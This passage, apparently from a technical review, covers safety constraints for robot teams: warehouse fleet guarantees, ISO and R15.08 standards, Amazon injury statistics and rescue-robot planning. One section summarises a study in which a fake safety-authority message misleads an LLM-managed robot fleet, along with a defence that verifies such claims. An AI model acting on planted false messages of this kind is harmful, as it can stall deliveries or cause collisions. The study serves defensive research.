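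Eder and colleagues prove that robots never collide and that every trip finishes in finite time unless the dispatcher cancels or replaces it. This guarantee is stronger than that of the repair step in RL-RH-PP. The proof assumes that every movement eventually ends and that each goal has a core node from which a robot can reach it and return without disturbing robots on the other core nodes. In two of the six tested layouts, a few storage locations needed one or two extra empty core nodes.

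The proof also assumes that the program carries out its checks correctly. Eder and colleagues acknowledge that coding agents tend to write tangled programs that are hard to audit. An operator would therefore want to test the safety layer separately, even if the whole program performs well.

The tests used detailed simulations of real warehouses run with technology from the automation company KNAPP. In the one layout for which KNAPP had tuned its own software, 65 robots completed 775 orders per hour with CGAR and 488 with KNAPP's software, a gain of 58.9%. CGAR also outperformed KNAPP's software in the other five layouts, by up to a factor of 7.6, but KNAPP had not tuned its software for them, so those margins are weak evidence of CGAR's advantage. No deployment is reported.

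The program's development also shows that the way software enforces a guarantee strongly affects throughput. The first version moved robots almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. Letting robots move simultaneously, as long as they kept a way back to the core nodes, raised throughput to about 350 orders per hour, and better routing and dispatching accounted for the remaining gains. The whole search took about 178 hours and $4,800 of computing.

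### A false report of a blocked aisle

Planners can also receive false information about the floor, especially if a language model manages the fleet and reads incoming messages. Bin Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated a message that appeared to come from a safety authority and reported nonexistent obstacles. Every test began after the language model had accepted the claim, so the study does not measure how often a model would be fooled.

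The planner still keeps the robots apart, so the immediate harm is delay. Robots whose routes cross the false obstacles detour through floor space that other robots had planned to use, so robots far from the reported area may also have to change course. If the false obstacles surround a delivery point, the robot bound for it cannot finish its task.

The proposed remedy, Verify–Adapt–Hold, treats the claim as unproven. A separate language-model module, which never receives the original message, gives each robot one of three roles. Some robots inspect the reported obstacles that matter most. A robot whose route would reach an unchecked obstacle too soon takes a temporary detour. The rest keep their original routes. Once any robot sees that a reported obstacle is not there, the planner can shorten the detours.

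Bin Khalid and Min measured how much of the unnecessary travel this avoided:

$$\text{containment}=1-\frac{\text{extra travel with the method}}{\text{extra travel if every robot acts on the claim}}.$$

If acting on the false claim would add 100 cells of travel, a score of 0.9 means the team travels only 10 extra cells. A negative score means the response adds more travel than acting on the claim would have.

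With 6 to 12 robots, containment was between 0.81 and 1.00. Small teams did less well. When false barriers crossed the routes of all three robots in a team, the score was −0.65, because sending one of only three robots to inspect them hurt performance more than driving round them did. Checking the whole claim before resuming work did even worse, scoring below zero in every condition where Bin Khalid and Min could calculate a score.

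No score could be calculated for missions with sealed delivery points, because a team that believes a delivery point is sealed never finishes. Verify–Adapt–Hold completed these missions, but with teams of six and nine it was slower than a simpler method that sent a few robots to inspect at once while the others stopped. The scores also leave out inspection trips made after the last delivery, which makes Verify–Adapt–Hold look somewhat more efficient than it is.

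Every claim in the tests falsely reported an obstacle. A false claim that a blocked aisle is clear could cause a collision rather than a detour. A true report of an obstacle would also be a harder test, because a robot that kept to its route would be driving towards a real obstacle. Its safety would depend on an inspector arriving first or on its own sensors, which had a range of two cells in these simulations.

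## Do constraints on robots protect warehouse workers?

Limits on how robots move protect warehouse workers from collisions, but they do little to prevent sprains and strains from fast, repetitive work. In one study, Amazon warehouses with robots had fewer severe injuries than those without, but many more of the less severe kind.

### Fences, scanners and stops

Most of the protection for people comes from equipment that works regardless of the fleet software's commands. The simplest method is to keep people and robots apart. International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) notes that many of Amazon's mobile robots work inside restricted areas. Staff sometimes have to enter these areas, for example to pick up a fallen parcel. Fortune (2019) described a belt that Amazon workers wear there, which stops nearby robots and slows others.

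Robots that share the floor with people, such as Amazon's Proteus, need onboard safety devices. A safety laser scanner typically monitors two zones in front of the robot. The robot slows down when somebody enters the outer zone and brakes when somebody enters the inner one. A pressure-sensitive bumper stops it on contact, and anyone nearby can press an emergency stop. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, contributed research to the European standards for scanners and bumpers.

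These devices act like a very simple shield because they replace an unsafe command with one to slow down or stop. Workers also need to know that the devices work. Amazon gave some floor robots "eyes" that turn towards people after employees said they were not confident that an approaching robot had detected them (Fortune, 2024).

### What the standards require

The main international standard for these vehicles, ISO 3691-4, covers both automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. Its latest revision (ISO, 2023) has requirements for brakes, detection of excess speed, emergency stops, detection of people in the vehicle's path, warning signals and restarting after a stop. Manufacturers must also verify that these protections work, including by testing whether vehicles detect people.

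The standard covers the vehicle and, in a binding annex, how to prepare the zones where it operates. According to Schmersal, a maker of safety equipment, this annex links the permitted speed to the free space around the vehicle and how it detects people. A vehicle that is safe in a wide aisle may therefore have to slow down in a narrow one. ISO (2026) has drafted a revision that was open for comment until 9 September 2026. Its scope excludes spaces open to untrained people, according to DIN, the German standards institute.

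The American R15.08 standard divides the responsibility into three parts, as ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, explains:

- Part 1 covers the robot itself. The manufacturer must document the environment in which the robot can operate at acceptable risk.
- Part 2 covers the installation of robots, including whole fleets, at a particular site.
- Part 3, new in 2026, covers the site's own duties during operation.

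Part 3 emphasises assessing risks and managing changes to the robots or their surroundings. Moving even one rack may create a blind corner that nobody considered when the robots were installed. R15.08 also assumes that the people around the robots have been trained.

### How far ahead must a robot detect a person?

A robot that detects a person keeps moving at full speed until its brakes engage, then slows to a halt. If its speed is $v$, its reaction time $t_r$ and its braking rate $a$, its stopping distance is

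$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose a loaded robot drives at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.4 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 0.8 metres before braking and 2 metres while braking, or 2.8 metres in total. A wet floor that halves the braking rate raises the total to 4.8 metres.

A person may also be walking towards the robot. At 1.6 m/s, a walking speed often assumed in safety calculations, they cover another 3.8 metres in the 2.4 seconds the robot needs to stop on a dry floor. The table gives the distances in metres.

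| Robot's speed | Stops within, dry floor | Stops within, wet floor | Must detect a walking person at, dry floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 m/s | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 m/s | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

A protective zone of 3 metres would be long enough for the fastest robot to stop on a dry floor if the person stood still. On a wet floor, the robot would still be moving at about 1.3 m/s after 3 metres. This is why Pilz, another maker of safety equipment, describes zones that change with speed. Similarly, ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards on machinery, based the minimum distance on a person's approach speed, the machine's stopping time and the detector's capability (ISO, 2010).

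No scanner can detect a person through a rack. If somebody steps out from behind the end of one, 0.8 metres ahead of a robot travelling at 2 m/s, the robot hits them before its brakes engage. At 1 m/s, it brakes but still hits them at about 0.45 m/s. To stop in time on a dry floor, it must approach the corner at no more than about 0.9 m/s. This speed limit has to apply before anyone is in view, so it slows every trip past that corner.

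### Why the learned policy stays outside

TÜV Rheinland (2021), a certification company, distinguishes safety functions from other functions in a vehicle's control system. A learned policy is normally one of the other functions. It may choose the route and propose a speed, while a separate safety controller limits the speed and can stop the robot.

The required reliability is one reason for this division. Schmersal states that ISO 3691-4 requires performance level "d" for detecting people, which ISO 13849-1 defines as fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a scanner and its braking circuit from the failure rates of their components and from how well the circuit detects its own faults. A neural network has no comparable component data. A developer relying on testing alone would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous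 failure to show the same rate with 95% confidence. That would take 100 robots more than three years of continuous operation, and a retrained policy would need a new test.

If the policy is outside the safety function, its mistakes should cause unnecessary stops rather than injuries, provided it cannot shrink the protective zone or switch off the scanner. The performance level describes how reliably the safety function works, but even a perfectly reliable scanner fails to protect people if its zone is too short for the robot to stop in time on a wet floor.

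### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

Recorded serious injuries from mobile robots are uncommon. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 23 such accidents, causing 27 injuries, in reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2015 to 2022. Most of the injuries were fractures of the legs and feet. The reports cover only very serious cases, such as those causing a hospital stay or an amputation, so they miss many lesser collisions.

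Robots also change the work people do around them. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional fulfilment centres. The version published in *ILR Review* in 2025 uses annual records from 141 centres between 2016 and 2020. Some of the data comes from records of more than 150 warehouses for 2016 to 2019.

Robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that kept an employee off work) but 77% more non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) attributes the drop in severe injuries to machines taking over heavy lifting and long walks. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive-motion problems, and often lead to lighter duties.

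These percentages imply a higher total injury rate in robotic centres whenever traditional centres have more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones. For example, if a traditional centre had three injuries of each kind per 100 workers, a robotic centre would have 1.8 severe and 5.3 non-severe injuries, or 7.1 in total instead of 6.

To test whether work pace was responsible, Burtch and colleagues looked at busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale. They used a *triple difference*, which compares busy with normal periods, strains with other injuries, and robotic with traditional centres. Suppose that in a busy period, strains at a robotic centre rise from 10 to 18 and other injuries from 5 to 7. At a traditional centre, strains rise from 8 to 11 and other injuries again from 5 to 7. The triple difference is

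$$\big[(18-10)-(7-5)\big]-\big[(11-8)-(7-5)\big]=5.$$

Longer hours and temporary staff would affect both types of centre and would tend to raise cuts and bruises too. The five extra strains therefore probably have a cause specific to robotic centres when they are busy. In the real data, Burtch and colleagues also found a larger relative increase in sprains and strains at robotic centres.

Thousands of online posts by workers support this explanation. Workers at robotic centres described the job as less exhausting, but some reported pick rates (the number of items they had to pick per hour) two to three times as high as elsewhere. Nobody verified these posts independently, and people with complaints may be more likely to write them.

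The study does not prove that robots caused all of the difference, because robotic centres may differ from traditional ones in other ways, such as the goods they handle. They may also be better at finding light work for injured staff, which would move some injuries from severe to non-severe in the records without making anyone safer. Such reclassification would not explain the extra strains in busy periods, so the evidence on pace is stronger than the evidence for the exact figures of 40% and 77%.

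### Amazon's figures and the unions'

Amazon disagrees that robots make its warehouses more dangerous. Its published data for 2022 show lower rates of recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) and lost-time injuries (those that keep the worker off work) at robotic sites than at others. These data are more recent than the study's, but simple averages do not separate the effect of robots from other differences between sites.

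Amazon reports that its global recordable incident rate fell by 43% from 2019 to 2025, and its lost-time incident rate by 70%. These figures do not separate robotic sites from others. Strains and similar injuries still made up more than half of recordable cases.

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US trade unions, analysed the records that Amazon submits to OSHA. Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) gives these rates per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's US warehouse and logistics sites:

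| Year | Lost-time injuries | Light-duty injuries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

Lost-time injuries fell by more than half, but light-duty injuries, which leave workers able to do some work but not their normal job, rose by about a third. A falling lost-time rate can therefore mean that more injured people stay at work on other tasks.

The measured improvement also depends on the starting year. The coalition measures from 2020, the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate, and finds that the total rate fell by only 10% by 2024. Amazon measures from 2019. A US Senate committee found that injuries decreased in 2020 when Amazon eased production pressure because of COVID-19, so 2020 is an unusually low baseline. According to the coalition's account of the committee's findings, an internal Amazon team then recommended reducing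 that pressure to prevent injuries, but the company's leaders mostly rejected the recommendation.

Amazon disputes the link between speed and injuries. According to 3E, the company says its deliveries are faster because it has more warehouses closer to customers, not because it pushes workers harder. Amazon also notes that OSHA withdrew all but one of its ergonomic citations in a settlement.

Comparisons with other companies are disputed too. The coalition counted 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. The coalition counts light-duty cases as serious, while Burtch and colleagues classed them as non-severe. This difference helps explain why the coalition earlier found more serious injuries at robotic sites (54% more in 2019, according to OnLabor), while the study found fewer severe ones. Amazon objects that the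 coalition's robot data are old, and told The Nation (2024) that its competitors report injuries under different codes. The coalition objects that Amazon compares itself with industry averages that include Amazon's own injuries.

All these rates depend on what employers record. In a University of Illinois Chicago online survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 69% said they had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion from the job (reported by Fortune, 2023). Injured workers may have been more likely to respond, but official counts could miss much of this harm.

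### Adding pace to the constraints

A collision limit cannot prevent these injuries, because it restricts only collisions. Suppose robots bring a worker 100 items an hour under one joint policy and 400 under another, and neither policy causes a collision. Both policies satisfy the limit, so an algorithm that maximises throughput will choose the faster one.

A reporter who investigated Amazon told Marketplace (2020) that workers had to pick around 100 items an hour when they walked between shelves, and up to 400 when robots brought the shelves to them. Over eight hours, that raises the total from about 800 picks to as many as 3,200, or from one every 36 seconds to one every 9. The robots also eliminated the walking, which had given workers' arms and shoulders a rest.

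Designers could add a second constraint, on the pace of work, but limiting only the average pace would be a poor choice. A limit of 250 picks an hour, averaged over 50 working weeks, would allow 46 weeks at 240 and four at 365. Those four weeks could be the sales periods, when injuries already peak. The coalition counted 1,032 serious injuries at Amazon in the week of Prime Day 2024, up from 770 the week before, although part of that rise may reflect extra hours worked. A limit on queues at human stations, like the one Sengupta and colleagues used for totes, would not solve the problem either, because people can keep a queue short by working faster.

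Strain is also harder to measure than a collision. It can build up over weeks, so a training algorithm would need a substitute measure such as picks per hour, reaches above shoulder height or time without a break. Robots can reduce some of these directly. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, handles items stored beyond comfortable reach. Workers may lose the benefit if managers then expect more picks.

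Somebody still has to decide what pace is acceptable, using evidence about injuries and with the agreement of the people doing the work. Enforcing that pace would be easier, because the fleet software already controls when each shelf arrives at a station and could apply an hourly limit as a hard constraint, including on Prime Day.

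## How are rescue teams constrained in unknown and dangerous places?

Robots in a rescue team must avoid collisions, keep out of fire and off ground that may give way, save enough charge to get back, stay in radio contact or be able to regain it, and not hurt the people they are looking for. They have to check these limits against an incomplete map, so an action that looks safe on the map may be unsafe.

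A warehouse system can usually check a hard constraint against something close to the true state $s_t$. A rescue robot has only a rough estimate $\hat s_t$, so it checks

$$c(\hat s_t,a_t)\le 0\quad\text{when what matters is}\quad c(s_t,a_t)\le 0.$$

Conditions can differ from the robot's map wherever the robot has not looked, has measured badly, or last looked some time ago. A designer can treat unseen places as dangerous and make the robot inspect them before it enters. This precaution does not help if a corridor catches fire after the robot has scanned it and found it clear.

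### Enough charge to get back

Suppose a drone has 24 minutes of usable flight, after setting aside a reserve. It flies out at 10 m/s and returns against the wind at 6 m/s. If it turns back after $D$ metres, the whole trip must fit into 1,440 seconds:

$$\frac{D}{10}+\frac{D}{6}\le 1440\quad\Rightarrow\quad D\le 5400.$$

It can safely fly at most 5.4 km away, taking 9 minutes to fly out and 15 to fly back. Without wind, it could fly at 10 m/s both ways and reach 7.2 km.

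The drone would have to turn back before half charge. At half charge, after 12 minutes, it would be 7.2 km out and would need 20 minutes to return, so its usable charge would run out 2.9 km from base. Each minute spent searching also shortens its range by 225 metres.

The limit is only as reliable as the wind estimate. If the drone turns back at 5.4 km and then flies at only 5 m/s, it needs 18 minutes to return but has charge for 15, so it comes down 900 metres short unless the reserve covers the difference. An average-cost constraint would be little use here, because spare charge on one drone cannot keep another in the air.

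Yazıcıoğlu (2025), in *Hierarchical MPC Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Search and Rescue Robots*, makes safe return a hard constraint for a team whose charging station also moves. The station follows a schedule of stops. Robot $i$ may take an action only if it can still reach at least one stop $j$ with enough energy and in time:

$$\epsilon_i\ge\epsilon_i^{\text{crit}}+\delta^{\text{energy}}_{i,j},\qquad t\le t_{j+1}-\delta^{\text{time}}_{i,j}.$$

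Here $\epsilon_i$ is the robot's charge, $\epsilon_i^{\text{crit}}$ is its reserve, and the two $\delta$ terms are the energy and time it needs to reach the stop. The station waits there until $t_{j+1}$ at the latest. A moving station can follow the search and shorten the trips, but a robot that arrives late can now be stranded even if it has plenty of charge.

In simulated searches, Yazıcıoğlu's coordinated teams finished faster than teams that did not cooperate. But each robot estimates its return trip from its own local map. If a staircase on that map has collapsed, the robot can satisfy the constraint at every step and still be unable to return.

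### Keeping or regaining radio contact

A robot can stay in contact through its teammates, so the connectivity constraint applies to the whole network. In *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) express this constraint with a matrix $L$, the *Laplacian*. Each diagonal entry is the number of radio links one robot has, and the off-diagonal entries for each linked pair are −1. The network is connected exactly when the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is above zero.

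For three robots in a chain, A–B–C, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. If the link between B and C breaks, they become 0, 0 and 2. The second-smallest eigenvalue has fallen from 1 to 0, which means the team has split.

If robots must stay in contact with base at every step, some of them have to serve as relays. With a radio range of 120 metres, a drone 500 metres from base needs at least four relays, which is more than most rescue teams can spare. A looser rule lets robots lose contact as long as they can restore it later.

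Lin and colleagues studied how a drone swarm restores contact after losing between 5% and 95% of its members. They trained a policy in simulation on swarms of 20 and ran it unchanged on swarms of up to 500. Each drone's input covers at most eight working neighbours, three failed ones and a meeting point agreed before the flight, so it does not grow with the swarm.

Their problem statement includes a hard constraint on the distance between drones, but training replaces it with a penalty:

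$$r_i^{\text{safe}}=-\omega\sum_j\max(0,\ D_{\text{safe}}-d_{ij}).$$

A drone that is 12 metres from another when the safe distance is 15 metres loses $3\omega$ of reward. It may still come that close if reconnecting earns more reward than it loses.

The learned policy reconnected the swarm in every test case, with starting sizes of 100, 200 or 500 drones, and took 20.14 seconds on average. There were 0.161 collisions per drone, where a collision meant coming within 10 metres. Two simpler methods show how reconnecting the swarm conflicts with avoiding collisions. Flying every drone straight to the centre reconnected the swarm in 99.8% of cases, but collisions rose to 1.173 per drone. A more cautious method had slightly fewer collisions than the learned policy, at 0.131 per drone, but reconnected the swarm in only 47% of cases.

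With the learned policy, the drones still reconnected in 99.8% of cases when Lin and colleagues added position errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres. But the drones flew in open air, where a link depends only on distance. Inside a ruined building, a single concrete wall can cut even a short link, and the robots may not know where the walls are.

### Drones that provide the network

Drones can also serve as temporary radio masts for people on the ground. In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train such a team under both average-cost and hard constraints. The average-cost constraints use Lagrange multipliers to limit totals such as energy use over a mission. The hard constraints set a minimum separation and a minimum charge, and a shield enforces them by making the drone hover and cut its transmissions.

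The drones must also deliver every position message to one another. Training enforces this with multipliers and a penalty that grows while violations continue. The requirement applies at each step, but whether the drones meet it depends on whether training succeeded.

In simulation, the shielded team met the message requirement and sent about 55 megabits per second to the ground station. Training without the shield also reached full reliability but settled at about 48 megabits per second. The shield seems to have helped by keeping the drones out of situations that taught them nothing useful. MAPPO-Lagrangian reached 60 megabits per second but lost some messages. Peng and colleagues also tested the method on a post-disaster emergency network, and report near-zero violation rates in both applications.

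Hovering is a reasonable response when two drones are too close, but a poor one when a drone is low on charge, because hovering uses more of it. A fixed minimum charge is also a weaker safeguard than a limit based on the energy needed to return to base, since 20% may be ample beside the base but far too little 5 km away.

### Safe on the map

*PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026), from TU Delft, combines several of these hazards in one simulator. The work covers the search for victims, the division of work between robots, and the journey to the exit. The simulated buildings are grids of rooms and corridors with spreading fire and unstable ground.

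The simulator holds the true state of the building, and each robot keeps its own map of walls, fire, ground risk, victims and other robots, with a confidence value for each cell. Unseen cells start as clear and firm, with zero confidence. A cell's confidence rises towards 1 with each scan and falls while the cell is out of view.

Unstable ground can throw a robot into a neighbouring cell. In the tests of planners, the probability was

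$$p=\max(0,\ v-q)^2,$$

where $v$ is the true risk of the cell and $q$ is the robot's confidence about it. On moderately risky ground, with $v=0.6$, a confidence of 0.35 gives a probability of about 6%. Once confidence reaches 0.6, the probability is zero. This is generous to the robot. A machine that has studied a loose slab can cross it more carefully, but the slab is still loose.

Dimša and colleagues compared three planners that each look four steps ahead. The first requires only the planned cells to be safe. The second adds a fixed margin, so every cell the robot might slip into must be safe too. The third applies this margin only where the robot's map implies that a slip is possible. In each of 500 buildings, a single robot had 300 steps to find 12 victims.

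| Planner | Found all victims | Found all without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Fixed margin | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Adaptive margin | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The fixed margin kept the robot out of narrow passages, so most searches ran out of time. The adaptive margin let the robot wait at a gap, scan it again, and go through once its confidence was high enough. The robot didn't hit a wall or a victim with either margin.

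That protection depended on accurate measurements. If the true risk is 0.6 but the robot measures 0.2, and its confidence is 0.35, it calculates that a slip is impossible and drops the margin, although the real probability of a slip is 6%. When Dimša and colleagues allowed measurement errors of up to 0.4, the robot hit a wall or a victim in 9 of 250 runs, compared with none when errors were limited to 0.2.

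Robots using the fixed-margin planner also drove into fire more often than those using the planner with no margin. Dimša and colleagues suggest that if a robot's own cell catches fire, the rule can forbid every escape because the robot might slip back into the flames, so it waits in the fire. They did not test this explanation.

### A learned explorer and its backup

Planning four steps ahead takes computing time, so Dimša and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose each move directly from the robot's map. The network has a memory of earlier observations. On 50 new maps, it found every victim in 50% of runs, compared with 12% for a network that received only the last four observations.

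The robot's reward limits collisions through penalties. The robot earns 10 points for finding a victim and 50 for finding them all, and loses 0.1 for hitting a wall and 1 for hitting a victim. An early version also penalised time near fire or on risky ground, and the robot learned to stay still.

A shield checks each proposed move against the robot's map. The destination and the cells around it must be free of victims and fire, and their measured risk must be below 0.5. If the move fails this check, the fixed-margin planner supplies another. One version also switches to the planner permanently after the robot goes 40 steps without seeing anything new. Dimša and colleagues tested all of these methods on 250 small maps with six victims.

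| Controller | Found all victims | Collisions per run | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 43% | 117.7 | 12 ms |
| With shield | 30% | 0 | 40 ms |
| With shield and permanent switch | 40% | 0 | 53 ms |
| Fixed-margin planner | 36% | 0 | 129 ms |
| Planner with no margin | 94% | 0.2 | 274 ms |

The shield removed the collisions but cut completion from 43% to 30%. It replaced about 37% of the policy's moves, often enough to disrupt the search. Switching to the planner after a stall reversed most of the drop in completion.

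The unshielded policy's 43% makes it look better than it is, because robots in this simulator can hit walls more than a hundred times without damage. The zeros also overstate safety, because they count contact with walls and victims, but the software did not record contact with fire in these tests. The shield enforces a hard constraint on the robot's map, but does not guarantee safety in the building itself.

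The planner with no margin did best by far. The maps probably helped, since their corridors were three cells wide and had firm ground. In the earlier test, on more dangerous maps, the same planner collided in almost half its runs. It takes 274 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for many ground robots, so the case for the learned policy is weak unless computing power is very limited.

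### Air and ground robots with one filter

A run-time check can also fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead. In *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2026) trained two flying robots and one ground robot to find three targets in a 10-metre square. Robots within 4.5 metres of each other exchange learned messages.

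Before each move, a filter works out everywhere the neighbouring robots could be 0.1 seconds later. It then scales the proposed command down, in steps from 100% to zero, until the robot's path avoids all those places. The filter is meant as a hard constraint on collisions between robots. Training also adds a penalty of 8 points for each collision.

The filter can reduce a command but cannot reverse it. A command of zero stops the ground robot but only cuts the thrust of a flying robot, which keeps moving. With the published mass and drag, a flying robot moving at 1 m/s would coast for about 4 metres. It can therefore pass every check and still reach a point where no permitted command prevents a collision. Requiring a backup plan that ends in a safe stop, as a predictive filter does, would prevent this.

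In 200 simulated runs, teams typically reached one or two of the three targets. Calzolari and colleagues describe the runs as safe but give no collision counts, so the results do not show how well the filter worked.

### A supervisor for four robots

PA-SaR's supervisor is a central program that combines the robots' scans into one map and assigns places to search. It uses an auction. For each free robot and each task, it computes

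$$U=B\,C-\text{distance}-\text{overlap},$$

where $B$ is the value of the task, $C$ is the robot's suitability for it, and the last term is a charge for searching near a teammate. The best pair gets assigned, and the auction continues with the rest. New discoveries, blocked routes and robots that stop making progress can trigger another auction.

Dimša and colleagues tested teams of four robots in 216 buildings with 20 stationary victims each. All the robots used the planner with no margin, so these results are not evidence about the learned explorer.

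| Team | Found every surviving victim | Steps to see 90% of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor assigns tasks | 91.7% | 151 |
| Robots share a map only | 75.9% | 153 |
| Robots work separately | 50.5% | 201 |

Sharing a map accounted for nearly all the gain in speed. Assigning tasks then helped the team finish, because fewer robots searched the same rooms. Collisions between robots fell from 15.58 per mission when the robots worked separately to 0.99 with the supervisor. The supervisor sent the robots to different places, so they met less often, but it did not enforce a hard limit on collisions.

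The completion figures leave out victims whom the fire had already killed. With ten fires at the start instead of one, the supervised team's completion fell to 54.6%, and in some of the searches counted as complete, people who were alive when the robots went in died before the robots reached them.

The supervisor also receives every robot's scans without interruption. If concrete blocked the radio, the team's performance would drop towards the level in the bottom row of the table, where half the searches were incomplete.

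### More exploration, fewer rescues

In another test, each team had three explorers and one robot that could lead people to the exit. The supervised team explored faster but rescued fewer victims, an average of 2.21 out of 10 compared with 2.83 for the robots that worked separately.

The single rescue robot was a bottleneck. The supervisor also created rescue tasks only for victims that robot had detected, so a detection by one of the three explorers could not lead to a rescue task. These limits explain why faster exploration did not help, but not why rescues fell. The supervisor may have drawn the rescue robot away from people by spreading the team out, though Dimša and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

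In a test where every rescue robot could guide people, the average number of rescues rose from 3.08 with four robots to 3.35 with six. A curve fitted to the results predicts almost no further gain from adding two more.

How a robot guided people mattered more. The simulated victims follow a robot only if they trust it enough. Their trust rises as the robot approaches and as their surroundings become safer, but a step into danger lowers it three times as much as an equal step out of danger raises it. One policy always led victims towards the exit, while an adaptive policy went back for those who had lost sight of the robot and waited for those who fell behind. With four robots, the adaptive policy rescued 3.08 people, compared with 2.34 for the other policy. Deaths hardly changed, at 2.05 compared with 2.13, so most of the extra people rescued would otherwise still have been inside when time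 ran out.

The guidance policy has no constraint against leading someone through fire. It takes the shortest route through cells without walls, and the simulated victims who follow are modelled not to step into flames. Real people in smoke may not see the danger, and some will follow a robot anyway. A safer policy would apply the hazard limits to the victim's path as well as the robot's.

### May a robot be risked to save time?

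Suppose a robot can reach a trapped person in 4 minutes over unstable ground, with a 10% chance that it never arrives. A route over firmer ground takes 10 minutes, with a 1% chance that it never arrives. If the robot fails, another reaches the person 25 minutes after the first set out. Each minute of waiting lowers the person's chance of survival by one percentage point.

The average wait is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 25 = 6.1 minutes by the short route and 10.15 by the firm one. The short route therefore adds about 4 percentage points to the person's chance of survival and 9 to the chance of losing a robot. A designer can compare the routes with

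$$\text{score}=P(\text{person survives})-w\,P(\text{robot lost}).$$

The weight $w$ is the number of lives that the loss of a robot counts for. The short route is better if $w$ is below 0.45. A value that high would be absurd for a team with spare robots. But if this is the only robot, and it would probably find another survivor in the next hour, $w$ could easily be 0.5. A wrecked robot can also block the only way in, which is another reason to set $w$ higher.

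A chance constraint that limits the risk of losing a robot to 5% on any trip would instead rule out the short route, however little time the person has. This suits a rescue badly because the limit is the same whether someone is dying or nobody is there. A limit that loosens once the team has located a survivor would be better.

The return-energy limit involves the same choice. A drone that must return can search up to 5.4 km away, while one that doesn't have to could fly 14.4 km and deliver a radio.

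PA-SaR's settings together determine how much danger a robot accepts and for whose benefit, though Dimša and colleagues present the controller weights as tuning parameters. The controller gives risky ground a weight of 10 when a robot explores on its own and 5 when it follows an assigned route. The supervisor values a rescue at 10,000 and an exploration task at 100, and deducts nothing for unstable ground along the way. It never plans a route through known fire, even to reach a victim.

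Avoiding harm to victims should be a hard constraint rather than another term in the reward. Under the learned explorer's reward, finding one victim offsets the penalty for hitting another ten times. A hard constraint prevents that trade-off, at least for the people on the robot's map. It cannot settle every case, since leaving an injured person where they are may be as dangerous as moving them. A rescue commander should make those decisions. The commander should also set the acceptable risk to the robots before they go in, because a robot that has lost radio contact cannot request permission.

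## How have robot teams fared in disaster exercises and real disasters?

In realistic exercises, robot teams have searched large parts of unfamiliar courses under one person's command, but they often lost robots. The teams relied on conventional planners, hand-written rules and human supervision for safety. Machine learning helped individual robots walk and recognise objects, but it did not coordinate the teams.

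The best-documented exercise is the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organised. Eight teams brought robots to its final in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021.

### Forty objects in an hour

The final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge took place on a course that combined tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022, *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*). Teams earned one point for each report that named the right kind of object and gave its position to within 5 metres. They could submit at most 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. Smoke machines and trap doors made the search harder.

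Only one person, the human supervisor, could command the robots and see their data during a run, according to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022). A team therefore could not give each robot its own pilot. Robots also had to work alone for minutes at a time when they lost radio contact.

Teams CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23, and CERBERUS won because it had reported its last object earlier. Team MARBLE came third with 18, and Team CoSTAR came fifth with 13. Even the best teams missed 17 of the 40 objects. The score did not measure safety, since teams lost no points directly when a robot fell over.

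### Team CoSTAR's three runs

CoSTAR, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory led, made two 30-minute preliminary runs before the final. Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2025), in *An Addendum to NeBula*, report these results:

| Run | Robots | Distance | Objects found | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preliminary | 7 | 2.29 km | 1 of 20 | Camera failure disabled object reports |
| Second preliminary | 5 | 1.63 km | 11 of 20 | Three robots stopped early |
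| Final | 7 | 1.05 km | 13 of 40 | Faults in the robots' walking and driving systems |

Only the second run went broadly as planned. The robots travelled furthest in the first run but found almost nothing, so distance alone is a poor measure of a search's success.

Even in the second run, a wheeled robot and a drone got stuck, and a four-legged robot fell. The four-legged robot lost radio contact ten minutes into the run and fell 80 seconds later, with 22 messages about possible finds still unsent. Another robot later came close enough to collect some of the data, and 10 of the messages reached the base station.

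Agha and colleagues blame the hardware faults on too little integration work, which they attribute to COVID-19 restrictions that kept the team away from its laboratory and robots. Limiting the robots' movements would not have prevented the camera failure.

### A blocked path and a slippery rock

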